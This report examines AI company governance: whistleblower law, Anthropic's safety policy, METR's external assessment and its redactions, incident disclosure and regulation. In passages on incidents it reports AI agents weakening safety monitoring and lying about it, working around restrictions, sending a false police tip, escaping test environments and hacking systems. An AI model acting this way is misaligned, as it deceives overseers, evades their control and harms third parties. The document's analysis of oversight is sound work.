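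A company's good policies do not guarantee that it will treat employees who object well. The Institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies, though some of the evidence is disputed. OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind says Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, but Google disputes his account. A British judge rejected similar claims from a Google sales employee, who said the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager.

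### Who SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives some AI employees legal protection that no company can withdraw. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing covered employees for certain disclosures or using contracts to prevent those disclosures.

The law defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The second ground matters because a company can create such a danger without breaking any rule, which was the gap that the "right to warn" letter had criticized.

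The employee can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, though they don't have to share a report with anyone accused in it.

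Coxon's case shows how narrow this protection is. He trained models and may not have counted as someone responsible for managing risk. He also alleged no violation and wrote to the public, which is not a protected channel. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only when they report suspected violations of the law. Hubinger and Marks relied much more on Anthropic's tolerance than on SB 53 when they posted their replies.

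Sending employees to officials before the press is reasonable because a public disclosure might reveal how to misuse a model. But it works only if the official understands the warning and is willing to act. If the official doesn't or isn't, SB 53 does not protect an employee who then goes to a journalist.

### Loyalty: shares and the mission

Unvested shares discourage employees from objecting even when nobody threatens them. Suppose an engineer has $3 million of shares due to vest over the next three years and thinks that criticising the company in public carries a 10% risk of dismissal. Speaking up would then cost the engineer $300,000 on average, before counting lost salary, and the engineer would get none of that back if the warning made everyone slightly safer. Resigning would cost more, because the engineer would be certain to lose all $3 million.

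Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His colleagues still stood to gain from it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was then planning a share listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. A listing makes it easier for employees to sell the shares they already own, so some may feel freer to leave afterwards. But those still waiting for large grants to vest may feel less free if the price rises.

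A company that wanted to hear honest objections could let employees who resign over a documented safety concern still receive the shares due to them in the following year. Some would invent a concern to collect the money, so an independent person would have to judge whether each concern was genuine. Few careless companies would agree to pay for criticism of themselves.

Belief in the mission can do more than money to discourage employees from objecting. Marks explained that AI developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. Someone who believes this can treat almost any bad news as a reason to stay. They may reason that their careful company has to keep up with a reckless rival, or that careful people must not abandon models that are becoming more dangerous.

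Hirschman described the same trap among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government. The worse the policy became, the more strongly officials could believe they should stay to prevent something even worse. This belief is hard to resist because it is sometimes true. Coxon thought people at Anthropic sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing ahead. Before a crisis, employees could protect themselves by writing down what would make them resign and giving a copy to a friend outside the company.

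### Is open debate a sign of health?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that its employees often argue with their leaders. *‘Argue with Dario’* reports that the company's head of growth has said it encourages staff to challenge Amodei openly on Slack, its internal messaging service. *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Amodei sharing his thoughts there from the company's early days and trusting employees to keep them confidential. This practice is harder to sustain now that the company is large and his words carry so much weight outside it.

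This counts in Anthropic's favour. Edmondson's research on psychological safety suggests that people who can speak without fear report more problems, so a company with a lot of visible disagreement may be healthier than a quiet one. Hubinger's reply is better evidence than the executive's description, because he told the public that his employer had no plan for its most important problem while the company was preparing to sell shares.

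Anthropic employees who say that AI might kill everyone are not contradicting their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%. An employee who publicly opposed one of Amodei's decisions, such as a launch date, and kept both the job and some influence would be better evidence that the company tolerates dissent. Internal debate may also leave employees feeling that they have acted even though nothing has changed. The Challenger engineers, for example, warned against the launch, but it went ahead.

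Outsiders can't read Anthropic's Slack, and they would learn little from a few arguments selected from it. They could learn more from how many safety objections staff raised in a year and how many of those changed a decision. The Future of Life Institute also suggests checking whether at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Any of these companies could publish its survey results without revealing anything about its models.

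## Can outsiders check what leaders say?

A company that published such survey results would still be reporting on itself. Outsiders can check its figures only if it opens its records, by choice or because a law requires it. In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers study its internal data for eleven weeks, and regulators in California and the European Union gained powers to penalise frontier AI companies.

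### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic chooses the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, the regular accounts it publishes of its models' dangers. It must consult its board on the choice and get approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their success should not depend entirely on working for AI companies.

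The reviewers see much more than the public. Anthropic may keep a passage from them only if the law forbids sharing it or if sharing it would endanger the company's legal rights. In the public version, Anthropic may also redact trade secrets, personal details and information that could help someone cause harm, and the policy allows redactions for other reasons. The company promises to mark every redaction and to try to explain each one briefly. Reviewers then publish their own view of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must protect confidential details but are otherwise free to criticise the company.

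These terms are generous, but they bind Anthropic only in limited circumstances. A full review is compulsory if a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can dramatically accelerate AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the company's conclusions. The Trust can also request a review of any report, but Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so when the August 2026 report came out.

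The review also comes late. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and decide what to do about the model before the board and the Trust receive it. Reviewers get the report within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. They can embarrass the company afterwards but cannot stop a release. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust begin.

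About once a year, an outside firm is supposed to check whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its safety policy. This would catch a missed deadline, but the firm does not have to check whether the procedures made anyone safer.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

In a review published in May, METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, wrote that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely designed to show much about risk. A few months later, Anthropic invited METR back for a longer study, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

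METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after its researchers had spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal records, including test scores for unreleased models. Most of the researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually mark.

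The figure is rough and changes with the method, as the numbers collected in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
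| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who answered informal polls thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and two is a good argument for outside measurement, because people inside the company could not easily tell how much their own faster work was speeding up the whole company.

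Outsiders who looked only at released models could have missed much of this. Three of the models in METR's analysis finished training between July and October, and Anthropic had released none of them. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without the internal models, a sceptic could still have explained the recent gains as a single jump.

### What the August report left out

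Under its policy, Anthropic treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In the example above, that would multiply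 the scale of training by about 76, compared with 81 for an acceleration of 2.

METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its researchers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

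Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's own staff had on the point that decided whether a threshold in its safety policy applied. Outsiders cannot tell whether someone chose the wording to reassure people or just shortened a complicated passage. In Anthropic's defence, METR could find the difference only because the company shared the private version.

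### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence removed, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It acknowledged that readers now have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

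Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whom NDTV describes as the company's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

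This argument is reasonable against publishing the evidence but much weaker against showing it to someone who doesn't run a rival laboratory, such as a government agency bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report. The argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, so an outsider can't tell which redactions the company would have made for safety alone.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. The dispute over OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team shows how useful it would have been to know this split. METR could have confirmed and published a single percentage each year, which would have told outsiders a lot about Anthropic's priorities while revealing little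 about how to build a model.

METR's own independence deserves some scrutiny. It accepts no payment from AI companies, but it uses free access and computing credits from them. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It disclosed all this itself and still published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

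The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove a word, though the reviewers had seen only the internal report. METR (2025) had found Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report justified on balance. Anthropic began redacting heavily when reviewers saw much more, yet even the redacted November report told the public more about the speed of Anthropic's research than the earlier reviews had.

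### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, sets out the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

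Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow studies and need permission to publish. The biosecurity group SecureBio was in this tier when it reviewed the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so readers should give its silence on any point less weight than METR's.

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, even though both companies' chief executives had praised independent evaluators in September. The terms Anthropic finally accepted were better than those it had reportedly sought, which suggests that METR's bargaining and some bad publicity achieved more than the chief executive's earlier praise.

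McCandlish has stressed that the November assessment began before this arrangement and was separate from it. The embedded team's first report, rather than the heavy redactions, will therefore be a test of the new terms.

Anthropic has compared the scheme to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's access may be similar, but if bank inspectors find a serious weakness, their agency can order the bank to fix it, while METR can only publish what it finds.

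Companies other than Anthropic have also given METR access, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Publication can change what a company does. In October, METR reported that it and Redwood Research had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the gaps that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this. OpenAI also says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run on its most capable models.

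### Who hears about an incident, and when

Leaders also reveal something about themselves by what they do when a model misbehaves and nobody outside the company knows yet. They can tell the people affected, tell the public, or wait and hope it stays private.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 20 October, it described two more troubling cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI suggested a harmless cause, excessive persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. A company that cared only about its image would probably have left out that admission.

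OpenAI was slower to tell the Australian government, one of the victims. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

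Anthropic's record is similar. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, the company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it gave up some realism in its testing by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

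In one of these cases, in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia. The police learned of it about two months later and called the delay unacceptable. Their system had marked the tip as spam, so they might never have found out if Anthropic had kept quiet. In a case like this, disclosure is better evidence of honesty than it is after the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim had its own reasons to investigate.

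Some problems lasted a long time because the company did not know about them. Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse. The discovery led it to revise its past assessment of chemical and biological risks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

If a company tells the people affected about an incident two months after it happened, it may have hidden the incident, which would be a failure of honesty, or only just noticed it, which would be a failure of monitoring. Companies could show which it was by publishing three dates for every incident: when it happened, when an employee first knew about it, and when the company told the people affected. A chief executive who wants trust could order this immediately, and it would not help rivals.

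Disclosing safety problems can get a company into trouble. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Companies that ran the same tests and said nothing would face less trouble for now, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory for all companies.

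### The European code on risk culture

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still obey the Act but refused to sign the code, arguing that it went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

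The safety chapter comes closer than any American law to regulating leadership. It requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk. Someone on the board or an equivalent body oversees how the company handles the risk, senior managers are responsible for managing it, another executive supports and monitors their work, and an internal or external auditor checks whether the whole system is adequate. Signatories must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

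Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the code lists signs of one. Leaders explain the safety framework clearly to employees. Employees can challenge decisions about risk. Pay and other incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and managers act on the reports they receive.

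Much of this fits Zohar's work, since the code directs attention to what employees experience as well as what leaders announce. An inspector can ask to see a survey or a record of what happened to reports from staff. But the code offers these as indicators and sets no minimum score, so a company could satisfy an undemanding inspector with a well-attended training day. Kroll and colleagues' warning about safety culture applies to regulators as well as chief executives.

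The code partly solves the problem of redactions. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and a report on each model that carries systemic risk. The public may see only a summary, but the AI Office can compare it with the full documents. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified.

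Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the law may not apply to the incidents of 2026. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law's exemption for research covers tests on unreleased models. If they are right, a company could escape scrutiny at that stage, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

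### When breaking a promise breaks the law

California's SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes their catastrophic risk assessment and the role outside evaluators played. xAI's late or missing model cards would be harder to defend under such a rule.

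The law also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, how they manage those risks, and whether they are following their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. It would probably be exposed to a penalty if an executive claimed that a test had taken place when it had not, but probably not if the executive called a model safe after an honest but mistaken test.

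Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. These summaries would help officials notice an acceleration like the one METR found while the models involved were still internal.

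The approach's weakness is that the company writes the framework it has to obey. Breaking a firm promise risks penalties, while wording such as "we may consider" carries hardly any risk, so the law could encourage the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised. Leaders can also talk about one document while the state enforces another. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it meets the requirements of laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance frameworks. Breaking the better-known policy may therefore not violate the law, although a false public statement about that policy still could.

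New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, then signed it in December 2025. The law sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will assess large developers and report on them each year.

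| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | State emergency officials, or another suitable authority if the danger is imminent | State officials | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
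| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

These deadlines are much shorter than the delays of 2026, but they would not necessarily have helped the Australian government or the Philadelphia police. Companies send the reports to regulators, not to the people affected. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic dangers, so it is not clear that either case would have qualified. The deadline also usually runs from when the company discovers the incident, so it gives the company no reason to look harder for one.

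The American penalties are also small for companies of this size. In the earlier hypothetical race between two companies, releasing early was worth $100 million more than waiting, so a $1 million fine would not have changed either company's decision. The laws may work better through embarrassment, since an attorney general's finding that a company lied about safety would be hard to dismiss as a campaigner's opinion.

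### What leaders risk in a share listing

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement, and investors can sue if it contains a false statement about something important or leaves out a fact that readers needed. They usually do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defences, but its directors and the executives who signed the statement can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Chief executives therefore have a personal reason to check what this document says, which they would not have for an essay or a post on X.

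Anthropic's filing shows the possible effect. In August, the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing for its listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

Fear of a lawsuit may have made Anthropic more forthcoming, but three other facts could also explain the change. METR had published its assessment five days earlier, the models had improved since the summer, and McCandlish had already promised an update on where the company stood against its policy. An outsider can at least conclude that the claim had been reviewed by lawyers and directors who would suffer if it proved misleading.

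The filing may also make outside review compulsory, because Anthropic's policy requires it for heavily redacted reports on models that have crossed this threshold. The company based its judgement partly on what it expected from future models, so it could argue that none of its current models has crossed the threshold, but this would be a bad time to rely on that argument.

Regulators have used securities law to penalize leaders for safety claims before. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, with misleading investors about the 737 MAX. The SEC alleged that after the first crash, they assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although they knew that its flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle the charges, without admitting or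 denying them.

However, these rules protect only investors, so a bystander harmed by a model has no claim under them. If someone bought Anthropic's shares at the offer price of $83 and they fell to $60 because a safety claim in the filing proved false, the buyer could seek up to $23 a share. If the price never fell, the buyer could recover nothing. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague statements, such as a promise to put safety first, because they assume no sensible investor relies on them.

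Forecasts are harder to challenge than statements of fact. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. Anthropic's statement about future models is a judgement of this kind, so an investor contesting it would need the evidence that the public version of METR's report lacks.

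### The argument over who should write the rules

By the autumn of 2026, nearly every leader of a large AI company supported some kind of outside check. They disagreed about who should carry it out and whether the law should require it.

Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body in July, while he was still running Google DeepMind. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers fund through fees. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Dario Amodei wanted evaluators embedded in every leading laboratory to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. Elon Musk suggested that rivals, including several Chinese companies, should test one another's models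 before release.

Sam Altman supported independent evaluators with employee-like access, and OpenAI went further by backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Backing the bill is more useful than praising auditors, because the law would bind OpenAI even if its leaders changed their minds. But a company risks little by supporting a bill until it has a real chance of passing, and OpenAI has changed its position on regulation before.

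Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who trusts market forces, saw no need for new laws, while Jack Clark of Anthropic wanted rules. President Trump's administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. One advantage of Huang's position is that it avoids the risk of officials writing a bad test into law and companies then spending years passing it. But market discipline depends on customers knowing what went wrong, and in 2026 they often learned this months later from the company responsible.

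Critics suspected the companies that welcomed oversight as well as those that resisted it. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The voluntary schemes give this criticism some support, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers and Anthropic decides each reviewer's tier. But these companies also know the most about the technology, and a regulator that ignored them would write worse rules.

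Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change how companies behave. She wants common standards of measurement, a way to report model failures to the right people outside the company, and a duty to fix those failures. Without these, she warned, an evaluation may become a "checkbox exercise". Her objection applies to all the companies' proposals, because their public discussion has mostly covered who gets access, and much less what happens if outside testers find something alarming.

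FINRA is a useful comparison because it can enforce its rules without relying on its members' goodwill. It can fine or expel firms, federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and the SEC has to approve its rules. An AI standards body without similar backing could publish a failed test, but the company could leave and release the model anyway. Legal backing does not guarantee that oversight works, however. In 2009, a review that FINRA commissioned found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover a huge fraud by the financier Allen Stanford.

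Rival companies, which Musk suggested as testers, would have the skill and the motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Companies that redact their research to keep it from competitors are unlikely to invite those competitors to run tests.

There is good evidence that inspectors can be unreliable when the companies they inspect choose them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant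 falsely, and the plants then polluted less.

Emissions from a chimney are easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, and METR has so far been more willing to criticise the company hosting it than the auditors in Gujarat were. A standards body could still use the Gujarat design by charging every frontier company a fee, assigning the evaluators itself and sending a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. At present, it would struggle to find enough qualified teams, so part of the fee would have to pay for training them.
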